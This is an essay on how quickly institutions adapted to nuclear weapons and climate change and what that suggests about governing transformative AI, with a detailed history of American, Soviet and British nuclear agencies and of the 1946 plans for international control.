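# How fast institutions adapted to nuclear weapons and to climate change, and what that suggests for AI

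## The claim of five years against thirty, and the terms needed to test it

Nuclear weapons and climate change are man-made global dangers that governments have had decades to respond to. People who want to know how quickly the world might adapt to artificial intelligence therefore often look to them.

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima and destroyed most of the city. Air forces had burnt down cities before, but had needed hundreds of aircraft. The United States government was also the bomb's only owner. It had paid for the bomb and built it in secret, and could reorganise itself around it without anyone else's permission.

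Climate change came on more slowly, and no single institution can control it. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it has the same effect on the climate whichever country or factory released it. A government that cuts its own emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. The emissions come from power stations, vehicles, factories and farms, which no one ministry controls. An effective response needs many governments and a very large number of firms to change what they do and sustain those changes for decades.

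People often summarize the two histories by saying that the United States rebuilt much of its government around the bomb within about five years of Hiroshima, whereas it took about three decades to get from the climate treaty signed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 to rules on what companies must tell their investors. They use the comparison to judge whether governments, regulators and treaties can change in time if very powerful AI is only a few years away. The nuclear case offers some hope that five years would be enough, while the climate case suggests that working rules for AI would not arrive until around the middle of the century.

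The very powerful AI in that question is usually called *transformative AI*. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as future AI that causes a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His examples included systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares rival definitions, found it far from obvious what would count as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This matters for timing because nobody can tell whether a law came before an event that can't be dated. A more usable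 definition is AI that changes the world on the scale of a whole civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when that happens, and is best given as a probability distribution over years.

### Three kinds of adaptation

An *institution* is a lasting organisation or body of rules, such as an agency, law, treaty or reporting standard. *Institutional adaptation* is lasting change in organisations or rules in response to a new technology or danger. A summit or speech does not count, nor does an emergency order that lapses after six months.

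Sometimes a government responds by *founding*, which means creating a new organisation whose main job is to deal with the problem. For example, a town might set up a fire brigade after losing a street to fire. It can do this quickly because one council makes the decision, finds the money and appoints the chief.

*Agreement between rivals* means binding commitments among states that distrust one another. For example, two countries whose trawlers have been ramming each other over a fishing ground adapt when they sign a treaty on catches and let each other's inspectors aboard. Neither can do this alone, and each has reason to fear that the other will cheat, so much of the work is finding ways to check compliance.

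*Integration*, which officials also call mainstreaming, makes existing institutions take a problem into account in their ordinary work. Wheelchair access is a familiar case. Countries changed their building codes without needing a new ministry, and then architects, builders and inspectors had to change their habits, one building at a time. This sort of change is slow, and it is hard to date because no single event marks it.

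The problem with the claim is that it compares the five years one government spent on founding with the thirty years many governments spent on integration. Other comparisons give a different impression. Washington and Moscow took far longer than five years to agree on binding limits on their arsenals, while governments had founded an international panel on climate science four years before the Rio treaty.

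Proposals for governing AI divide along similar lines. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, separates plans to adapt existing international bodies from plans to create new ones, and lists 49 proposals for new ones. Maas and Villalobos caution that states have lately tended to extend the norms and bodies they already have, and that enthusiasts who point to organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since.

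A new organisation reaches *readiness* when it can do the job it was founded for. A fire brigade exists in law once the council votes for it, but it cannot put out a fire until it has a pump, a station and a trained crew. Legislatures record the date of founding, but finding the date of readiness takes research and sometimes an argument about what the job was. Timing adaptation by the dates on statutes therefore makes founding look faster than it was. The quantity that matters for AI is the *lead time*, the years an adaptation needs from the decision to begin until it works.

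### Where the clock starts and stops

Every measurement of speed needs a *start event* and an *end event*, and the shorthand leaves both unstated. The five-year figure for the bomb starts the clock at Hiroshima in 1945, when the public learnt of it. The clock could also start in 1938, with the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom that powers the bomb. Scientists soon saw what fission might lead to, and the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret years before a weapon existed. If the clock starts in 1938 and stops in 1950, the United States took twelve years to adapt instead of five.

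The thirty-year figure for climate change also relies on a late start date. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for them, in 1988, but one critic cited by Maas and Villalobos points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before it. Counting from the start of those assessments, around 1970, turns thirty years into about fifty. On the dates behind the five-against-thirty claim, adaptation to climate change took six times as long as adaptation to nuclear weapons. If both counts start at the scientific beginnings, it took about four times as long. If they start at fission in 1938 and Rio in 1992, it took two and a half times as long. Adaptation to climate change was slower under all these choices, but the size of the gap depends heavily on them.

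Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars who study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test in 1945 treat them, at least implicitly, as a parallel to the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI systems than exist today. If that parallel is right, the five-year clock for AI has not started, and the relevant comparison is with what governments did about the bomb before Hiroshima. The organisations they set up in those years were mostly for building it.

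End events also need careful definition, because almost any announcement can pass for a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots that run on general AI models, counts a response as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag. This test is lenient in one respect, because a regulator can open a review and never finish it. For a new agency, a stricter end event is when it is ready to operate.

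Liu also divides the delay into three parts: the time until a technology's effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to an institution's response, and the time until help reaches the people affected. Governments already knew they had a problem by August 1945 and by June 1992, so the figures of five and thirty years measure how long they took to act and leave out how long they took to notice. With AI, noticing the problem may take up a good part of the time available.

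### The pacing problem

Lawyers and policy scholars use the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation."

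The term "pacing problem" goes back to Marchant's university, where the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics paid for the first years of the Pacing Project, which Marchant conceived with two colleagues, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The National Science Foundation gave the centre $266,296 in 2009 for a project on adapting law to rapid technological change, according to Arizona State University's *Keeping ethics on pace with high-tech evolution* (2009). The phrase then became the subtitle of a book that the three edited, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The idea is older than the name, since the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had complained in 1986 that technological change was outrunning the law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the concept to Marchant and colleagues and to the legal scholar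 Lyria Bennett Moses, who wrote in 2007. Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), preferred the account in Larry Downes's 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, in which technology "changes exponentially" while social, economic and legal systems "change incrementally".

The gap comes partly from slow procedure and partly from the way people write rules. Rules often describe a technology as it stands when they are drafted. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Better tests soon found traces of them in a great many foods, but Congress did not lift the ban for pesticide residues until 1996. Some AI rules already have the same problem, because they use the computing power spent on training to decide which systems need risk management. The *International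 AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now also make a system more capable by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. The same report contrasts AI systems that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Writers often mention the pacing problem together with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is difficult. Quicker procedures would not remove the early lack of knowledge, because a parliament able to pass a law in a month would still have to decide what to put in it.

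If Downes's formula has no exceptions, it contradicts the claim that institutions adapted to nuclear weapons in five years. But the literature on the pacing problem is mostly about legislatures, regulators and courts trying to govern technologies in private hands. In 1945 the American government owned the nuclear technology, so it could adapt by reorganising itself. Private companies have built the leading AI systems, so most of the work of adaptation falls to legislatures, regulators and courts, where the pacing problem applies.

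### What writers on AI use the nuclear analogy for

Writers on AI governance often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz calls the analogy "particularly prevalent and influential" and judges that nuclear models of governance appear dominant, especially in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Hatz bases this judgement on wide reading and did not count how often writers use other analogies. *AI is Like…*, Maas's 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, the new electricity and nuclear weapons. Writers who want an international organisation to enforce rules on AI most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, while those who want a scientific panel usually cite the IPCC.

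Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and kept 43. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The main finding is that authors find the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ. Some borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter a rush to superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from it, and several conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software.

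A *window of opportunity* is a short period, often after a shock, when large institutional change is politically possible. Bold proposals can also become respectable in such a period. In one window, from 1944 to 1951, serious people discussed handing atomic technology over to an international body, an idea that would normally have seemed naive, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews. Most of the ambitious plans of those years still failed.

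The speed of adaptation is not among Hatz's four areas. It comes up mainly as an objection, when authors doubt that an agency modeled on the IAEA could keep up with AI. Scholars have thus often used nuclear history to ask what institutions for AI should look like, but much less often to ask how long they would take to build. Hatz also relays the caution that the bomb is a single case, and that nobody can rerun the 1940s to see which features made the difference. That caution applies fully to any claim about speed.

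Researchers also disagree about whether AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the precedent to apply. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that the answer depends on the kind of AI. An international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. The looser governance of the internet may fit AI with minimal risks better. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that the dangers of AI are comparable to those of nuclear weapons but suspects that treaties like those for arms control would be too slow, because AI spreads much more easily.

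Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison more thoroughly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy and no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few states could control. They add that its military value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The strongest reply is that AI does have a scarce ingredient, since a handful of firms make the most advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get round the controls on those chips and that the firms' lead is temporary. Others who defend the differences overstate them. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, disputes the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because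 most proliferation crises were quarrels about where that line ran.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend upgrading the institutions that already govern consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing. This is integration, the kind of adaptation that takes thirty years in the shorthand, but they don't estimate how long it would take.

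## Founding new organisations after 1945

In August 1945 the American bomb programme was a secret branch of the Army Corps of Engineers, under General Leslie Groves. By the end of 1950 a civilian commission ran it, an independent air force had a command for dropping atomic bombs, a White House council advised the president on national security, and the United States belonged to a peacetime alliance with Western Europe. The five-year figure is roughly right for founding these organisations, but it leaves out a year of secret planning before Hiroshima and the years some of them took to become ready.

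### Plans made in secret before Hiroshima

The first organisation, President Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium, met for the first time on 21 October 1939, almost six years before the first bomb. Its members were the director of the Bureau of Standards and two ordnance officers, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the Army released days after Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1941, Roosevelt turned to five men for advice on policy, as Stimson (1947) recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. They were Stimson himself, the Secretary of War; Vice-President Henry Wallace; the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall; and the two scientists who ran wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. In June 1942, Bush and Conant sent Roosevelt a plan for full production, which he approved by scrawling "VB OK FDR" on the covering letter, according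 to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy. Bush and Conant expected a bomb by early 1944, and the first test came in July 1945.

Those bodies existed to get a bomb built. Planning for what would follow began in the summer of 1944 at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had built the first reactor. On 13 July Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from industry, wrote to the laboratory's director to ask for a study of the field's peacetime future. His committee delivered its "Prospectus on Nucleonics", now usually called the Jeffries Report, on 18 November. (Some histories date it to July, when Jeffries had only asked for it.)

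Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, argues that the report was as much a plan for organising a new field at home as an early plea for international control of atomic weapons, which is how historians have mostly read it. The committee's papers support this. Miles Leverett, an engineer from the oil business, wanted to open the field to companies. The physicist Lothar Nordheim feared private monopoly and wanted scientists with no commercial stake to supervise everyone else. The committee decided that universities and new government laboratories would do basic research, the government would pay for military work, and an independent industry would develop alongside them. The laboratories came quickly, because the Chicago laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory in 1946. The industry had to wait until 1954, when Congress first let private firms own reactors.

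In August 1944 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman recommended a peacetime version of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that Bush ran, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's making. A month later, meeting at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb so that it could be controlled by international agreement, and promised that British-American collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

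Bush was called to the White House on 22 September 1944 without being told the subject (*Bush's Memo of Conference*, 1944). Three days later, he wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was "appalled" because the president had negotiated on postwar relations without the Americans who had studied them and had thought the matter only part way through. In a memorandum to Stimson on 30 September, he and Conant wrote that secrecy had limits, that far more powerful hydrogen bombs were possible, and that only an exchange of information and international inspection could head off an arms race. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites two historians who trace this memorandum to alarm at Roosevelt's belief that America and Britain could keep a monopoly.

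Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb and its aftermath. Historians know it best for its meeting of 31 May, when the members agreed that the most desirable target was a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. The committee also worked on the peacetime agency. According to the notes of the Interim Committee (1945), on 19 July, three days after the first test, the members discussed a draft bill by two War Department lawyers, General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. They agreed to call the new body the Commission on Atomic Energy. They wanted to pay commissioners by the day, because they thought a salary would expose the posts to political pressure, and to let the commission keep patents secret. They also wanted universities to have as much freedom of research as national security allowed.

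The draft reserved four of the nine seats for Army and Navy officers, but Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the field was mainly military and that Congress would probably act sooner if the membership reflected this. Groves would have settled for some members with military experience. He also pointed out that his organisation could not inventory its holdings in the three months the draft allowed.

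Eighteen days before Hiroshima, the War Department already had a name, a structure and a draft law for the agency. The civilian takeover in January 1947 came after about 29 months, counting from Tolman's committee, or 17 months, counting from Hiroshima.

### Civilian or military control

After Japan's surrender the draft went to President Truman through the State Department, and two members of Congress introduced it as the May-Johnson bill. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant all testified for it, although in July two of them had wanted a different membership. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

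Many of their colleagues opposed the bill. Scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime. Those at Oak Ridge wanted to resume the free exchange of scientific information at once, according to a history from the Y-12 plant there. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago scientists recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill amounted to a judgement about how research is best done. The Army's part in drafting the bill made the scientists more suspicious. Royall had expected a strong military presence to speed the bill through Congress, but fear of military control stopped it. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

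Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile obtained a special Senate committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. It held daily hearings until 20 December, when he introduced a substitute bill that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he believed part-time posts would attract more eminent people. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he objected to civilians holding the finished weapons as well. Truman sided with McMahon. In a letter dated 1 February, Truman (1946) asked for sound legislation "with utmost speed" because domestic and international questions depended on it, including the plan for international control that American diplomats were about to take to the United Nations.

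The military's supporters did win concessions. Senators added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could follow the commission's work and appeal against its decisions. News in February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada also led them to tighten the secrecy rules. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, the House followed in July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Negotiating and drafting it had taken nearly a year, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

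The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians and a joint congressional committee to oversee it. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and made almost all information about atomic weapons secret. The secrecy rules ended most of the collaboration that Roosevelt had promised Churchill, a promise that most members of Congress had never heard of.

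The secret head start probably saved no time. The War Department had a draft bill ready in July 1945 and lost five months defending it. But the bill that passed kept much of that draft, including a single commission with a government monopoly, so the wartime planners at least shaped what Congress debated.

The commission replaced Groves's organisation at midnight on 31 December 1946. Truman's choice of chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company with many enemies in Congress. The fight over his appointment took up the commission's first three months, until the Senate confirmed him and his colleagues in April 1947.

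### Strategic Air Command and the National Security Act

On 21 March 1946 the headquarters of the Army Air Forces ordered that Continental Air Forces, which commanded the air units in the United States, be renamed Strategic Air Command. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, calls this an administrative procedure that gave some suggestion of the command's mission. "Strategic" meant that its bombers would strike the interior of an enemy country instead of supporting armies in the field. The renaming caused no dispute, but the armed services fought over who would own the bombers and the atomic bomb.

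That quarrel ran through the negotiations for the National Security Act, which Truman signed on 26 July 1947. Until then the War and Navy Departments had been separate, with only the president above both. The Army wanted a single department under one chief. The Navy feared that such a department would take away its aircraft and its Marines, and its secretary, James Forrestal, held out for a looser arrangement and largely got it. The Act put a Secretary of Defense over the services but gave him few powers, and Truman appointed Forrestal to the post. It also created the National Security Council to advise the president and the Central Intelligence Agency to replace a small interim intelligence group. It gave a legal basis to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a wartime committee of the service heads. The Air Force became a separate service on 18 September 1947.

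The settlement did not last long. Congress strengthened the Secretary of Defense in 1949 and created the Department of Defense. In April of that year a new secretary, Louis Johnson, cancelled the large aircraft carrier from which the Navy had hoped to launch atomic bombers. Senior naval officers then attacked the Air Force's bomber programme, and the whole theory of atomic bombing, before a House committee. Newspapers called this the revolt of the admirals, and the head of the Navy lost his job over it.

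### The alliance and the Soviet bomb

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in Washington on 4 April 1949. For the United States, it ended a tradition of staying out of peacetime military alliances in Europe that dated from the republic's first decades. Senator Robert Taft led the opposition, arguing that the treaty would commit the country to arming Europe, but the Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13. The treaty created a mutual defence commitment and a council, but the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation (NATO) had no joint military command until General Eisenhower opened one in April 1951, ten months into the Korean War.

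On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. In *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, Hewlett and Duncan (1972) see a sharp change in almost all of its work that summer. Within weeks officials were debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, perhaps a thousand times as powerful. The commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, met from 28 to 30 October and advised against an all-out effort. Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, agreed. The Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, and so did McMahon, who had written the law that put civilians in charge. Truman decided in favour of it on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test.

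On the same day, Truman ordered a review of the country's aims in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of planning, led the work, and the resulting paper, NSC-68, reached Truman in April. NSC-68 recommended a rapid and very expensive build-up of every kind of force. Johnson resisted the expense, and Truman sent the paper back for a cost estimate. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, and Truman approved NSC-68 as policy in September.

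### What the bomb caused

Before August 1945, the Atomic Energy Commission had no backers outside the people who knew about the secret bomb project, and nobody would have founded it without the bomb. The same is true of the hydrogen bomb programme.

The National Security Act is different, because its reforms came out of the Second World War and the United States would probably have made most of them even if the bomb had failed. The Army had asked for a single department in 1943, citing mainly the confusion before Pearl Harbor. Airmen had been asking for their own service since the 1920s, and Meilinger (2012), in *Bomber*, traces the idea of strategic bombing that justified it to a young officer's 1917 memorandum. By 1945 the air forces had sent out thousands of aircraft a day on that theory. The Secretaries of War and the Navy also appointed a Committee on Postwar Research during the war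 to plan for military science in general, according to *The Postwar Organization of Science*.

NATO came out of the Cold War. The communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Soviet blockade of Berlin that June persuaded European governments to ask for an alliance and the US Senate to accept one. Large American defence budgets also came from the Cold War, but only from its fifth year. Defence spending fell from about $83 billion in 1945 to about $9 billion in 1948, was still under $14 billion in 1950, and reached about $53 billion in 1953. The Korean War set off that rise, not Hiroshima or the Soviet nuclear test.

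Strategic Air Command got its name nearly two years before the decision to build a strong atomic striking force, which Moody dates to the end of 1947. He finds that no particular crisis prompted the decision. Officials had come to see the rivalry with the Soviet Union as a lasting military danger, and by then they also had the organisation and technical knowledge to respond.

The bomb did more than this sorting suggests, because it changed the purpose of the other reforms. It gave the new Air Force its main argument for funding. Moody notes that strategic air power looked like the only way to be strong at a price the country could afford, which partly explains why Truman could keep military budgets so low until 1950. The bomb also backed the promise to defend Western Europe, which the small American and European armies there could not have kept on their own. But the bomb did not cause the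 whole reorganisation of 1945 to 1950, since some of the changes were already under way.

### When the new organisations could do their jobs

As early as September 1945, the Army's airmen asked Groves for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, when the material on hand would have made one or two, according to Nuclear Secrecy. There was no approved programme for producing bombs that month.

The American stock of bombs grew slowly. The United States used two of its few bombs in tests at Bikini in July 1946. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, it found parts for perhaps seven, none assembled, and Lilienthal, its chairman, later recalled only one that would probably have worked. Assembling a bomb took trained technicians almost a day, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that puts the arsenal at about 25 bombs in mid-1948, 50 in mid-1949 and at least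 300 in mid-1950. Figures the government later declassified are higher for 1948 (50) and 1949 (170) but also about 300 for 1950. By the declassified figures, the airmen got their minimum of 123 after more than three years and their ideal number only after six.

Part of the delay was in manufacturing. Technicians had assembled the early bombs more or less by hand, and the first model that factories could make in quantity went into production only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, historians of the American arsenal. The commission had also taken over a declining organisation in 1947, which Hewlett and Duncan describe as "little more than the remnants" of the wartime establishment. Many of the scientists had gone back to their universities. According to Hewlett and Duncan's chapter *Research*, the staff at Oak Ridge worked in crumbling temporary buildings, and by March 1948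 no architect had been chosen for the promised new laboratory.

Brookhaven, on Long Island, fared better. A group of universities in the Northeast founded the laboratory in 1946, while Congress was still debating the new commission. Because the universities did not wait for the commission, they had chosen the site and signed a contract with the Army before it existed, and they broke ground for a reactor in August 1947. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the commission could never have made those decisions itself in what they call the chaos of 1947.

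Secrecy slowed both the armed forces and Congress. The Act kept the number of bombs from most of the officers who were supposed to plan their use, and Meilinger describes the effect on airmen as close to paranoia. In a 1949 speech, which the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recovered, Senator McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, or fifty, or five hundred. He had written the law and sat on the committee that oversaw it, but he said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

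Strategic Air Command was in worse condition than the commission. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Many people thought they were atomic bombers, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The about thirty aircraft that could belonged to a single group in New Mexico. Meilinger calls the command at that point "a weak rod" and blames demobilisation, tight budgets, secrecy and questionable leadership.

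General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in the autumn of 1948. According to General John Shaud's foreword to Meilinger's book, he found a few groups of B-29s with half their aircraft unfit to fly and crews only partly trained. Shaud also writes that LeMay walked into a hangar full of nuclear-armed bombers and found it guarded by one sentry, who had a ham sandwich but no weapon. The story may be exaggerated, since the bombs were still in civilian hands. LeMay then had his crews carry out a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and most of them missed by a mile or more. An atomic bomb that missed by that much might still wreck a city, but it would leave the target factory standing, and under the doctrine crews were meant to hit factories.

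LeMay drilled his crews constantly and rewarded the best with on-the-spot promotions, which the rest of the Air Force resented. The Korean War then brought him far more money than he had had before. When he left the command in 1957, it had nearly 224,000 airmen and about 2,000 bombers. It is hard to say which year the command became ready. Mid-1950, when there were some 300 bombs and crews who had practised with them for more than a year, is a generous choice, and 1951 is easier to defend.

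A civilian agency still held the weapons, and a bomber crew going to war would first have had to collect its bomb from it. Forrestal asked Truman in July 1948 to give the armed forces custody, and Truman refused. He handed over a small number of complete bombs only in April 1951, during the Korean War, and a wider arrangement followed in 1952.

Truman's quickest decision about the bomb was who could order its use. General Thomas Handy, the Army's acting chief of staff, had signed the order to attack Hiroshima. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman stopped further atomic attacks unless he expressly authorised them. A written policy took three more years. In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively, and left the decision to the president. The council gave no guidance on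 when he should use them, against what targets or for what purpose. That spring Truman had told the Joint Chiefs to prepare a war plan without atomic weapons, but James Forrestal, the defence secretary, stopped the work during the Berlin blockade.

For the next twelve years, the services and the regional commands each made their own plans for nuclear war, and the same target could appear in several of them. President Eisenhower ordered the first joint plan in 1960 (Wyrick, 2016, *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*). The Navy was about to send missile submarines to sea and feared that Strategic Air Command would take charge of them. As a compromise, officers from all the services drew up the plan together at the command's headquarters in Nebraska. The Joint Chiefs approved it in December 1960 as the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62).

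The plan provided for thousands of nuclear strikes across the whole communist bloc, including countries that might have had no part in starting the war. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs explained it to President Kennedy on 13 September 1961, and Kennedy rejected it as too inflexible to use. Wyrick blames Strategic Air Command, which he says had cut itself off from critics, punished dissent and kept applying bombing theories from the 1920s and 1930s that no longer fit. That seems right about the command's culture, but the plan also carried out Eisenhower's policy of threatening massive retaliation, which he had adopted partly to save money on armies. A 1962 version gave the president options to choose from.

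Physical control of the weapons came last. By 1960 American bombs were loaded under NATO allies' aircraft in Europe, and visitors from Congress's joint committee found a single American sentry with a rifle guarding several of them. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code from higher command. Strategic Air Command's bombers did not get such locks until the 1970s.

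This table measures the gap between founding and readiness, using tests that the founders would probably have accepted.

| Organisation | Founded | Test of readiness | Date met | Gap | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | January 1947 | Makes bombs in quantity | March 1949 | 2 years | 3½ years |
| Strategic Air Command | March 1946 | Has trained crews and enough bombs for its war plan | 1950 or 1951 | 4 to 5 years | 5 to 6 years |
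| NATO | April 1949 | Has a joint military command | April 1951 | 2 years | 5½ years |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, in law | July 1947 | Has one nuclear war plan for all services | December 1960 | 13 years | 15 years |

When the job was to build or train something, money and a determined manager got it done in two to five years. The joint war plan required services that had been rivals for generations to give up some of their independence, and it took several times as long.

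### Britain and the Soviet Union

The Soviet government, which had no legislature to persuade, founded its nuclear organisations faster than the American government did. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the commissar for internal affairs, in charge of the bomb, and set up a new directorate to run the factories. Soviet scientists had been working on the bomb since 1943, helped by designs that spies had taken from the American project, so the Soviet timeline also starts before Hiroshima. The first test came four years after Stalin's order. As in America, the means of delivery took longer. A Soviet bomber first dropped an atomic bomb in October 1951, and the aircraft was a copy of the B-29 that could not have reached most American cities and returned.

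Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister from July 1945, formed a secret committee of ministers on atomic energy within weeks of Hiroshima. His government announced a research establishment at Harwell that October, and Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act in November 1946, three months after Congress passed its own. By then the American act had cut Britain off from work that British scientists had contributed to. A handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Parliament learnt of it more than a year later. With much less money than the American and Soviet governments had, Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no squadron of aircraft able to carry them until 1955.

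## Agreement between rival states on nuclear weapons

While Congress debated domestic control of the bomb, American diplomats offered, on conditions, to hand it over to an international authority. They moved as fast as the founders of the domestic agencies. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United Nations had a commission on atomic energy, and the United States and the Soviet Union had each put a plan before it. But the two governments did not agree to any general restriction on nuclear tests until 1963, or to any limit on their missiles until 1972.

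### The plans of 1946

On 15 November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, declared that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and proposed a United Nations commission to control them. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed to a commission that December. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946), the first resolution the United Nations passed, set it up on 24 January by 47 votes to none.

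The General Assembly put the members of the Security Council and Canada on the commission. It asked the commission for proposals on sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting countries that complied from countries that cheated. The commission was to finish each stage of its work before starting the next. It answered to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

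The American delegate needed a plan to present, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked five consultants to write one. Lilienthal, who had not yet moved to the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They toured the bomb factories and finished in under eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

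The consultants did not believe that inspections alone could police atomic energy, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and an inspector at a national power plant would have to work out what its owners intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. If a government then opened its own uranium mine, the mine itself would prove the violation. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Nations could still do research and run power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. The consultants were wrong to think fuel could be denatured in this way.

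Acheson's committee worried about how much the United States would have to reveal. In a covering letter, its members estimated that the facts needed for the negotiations alone might save a well-equipped rival as much as one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. They left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

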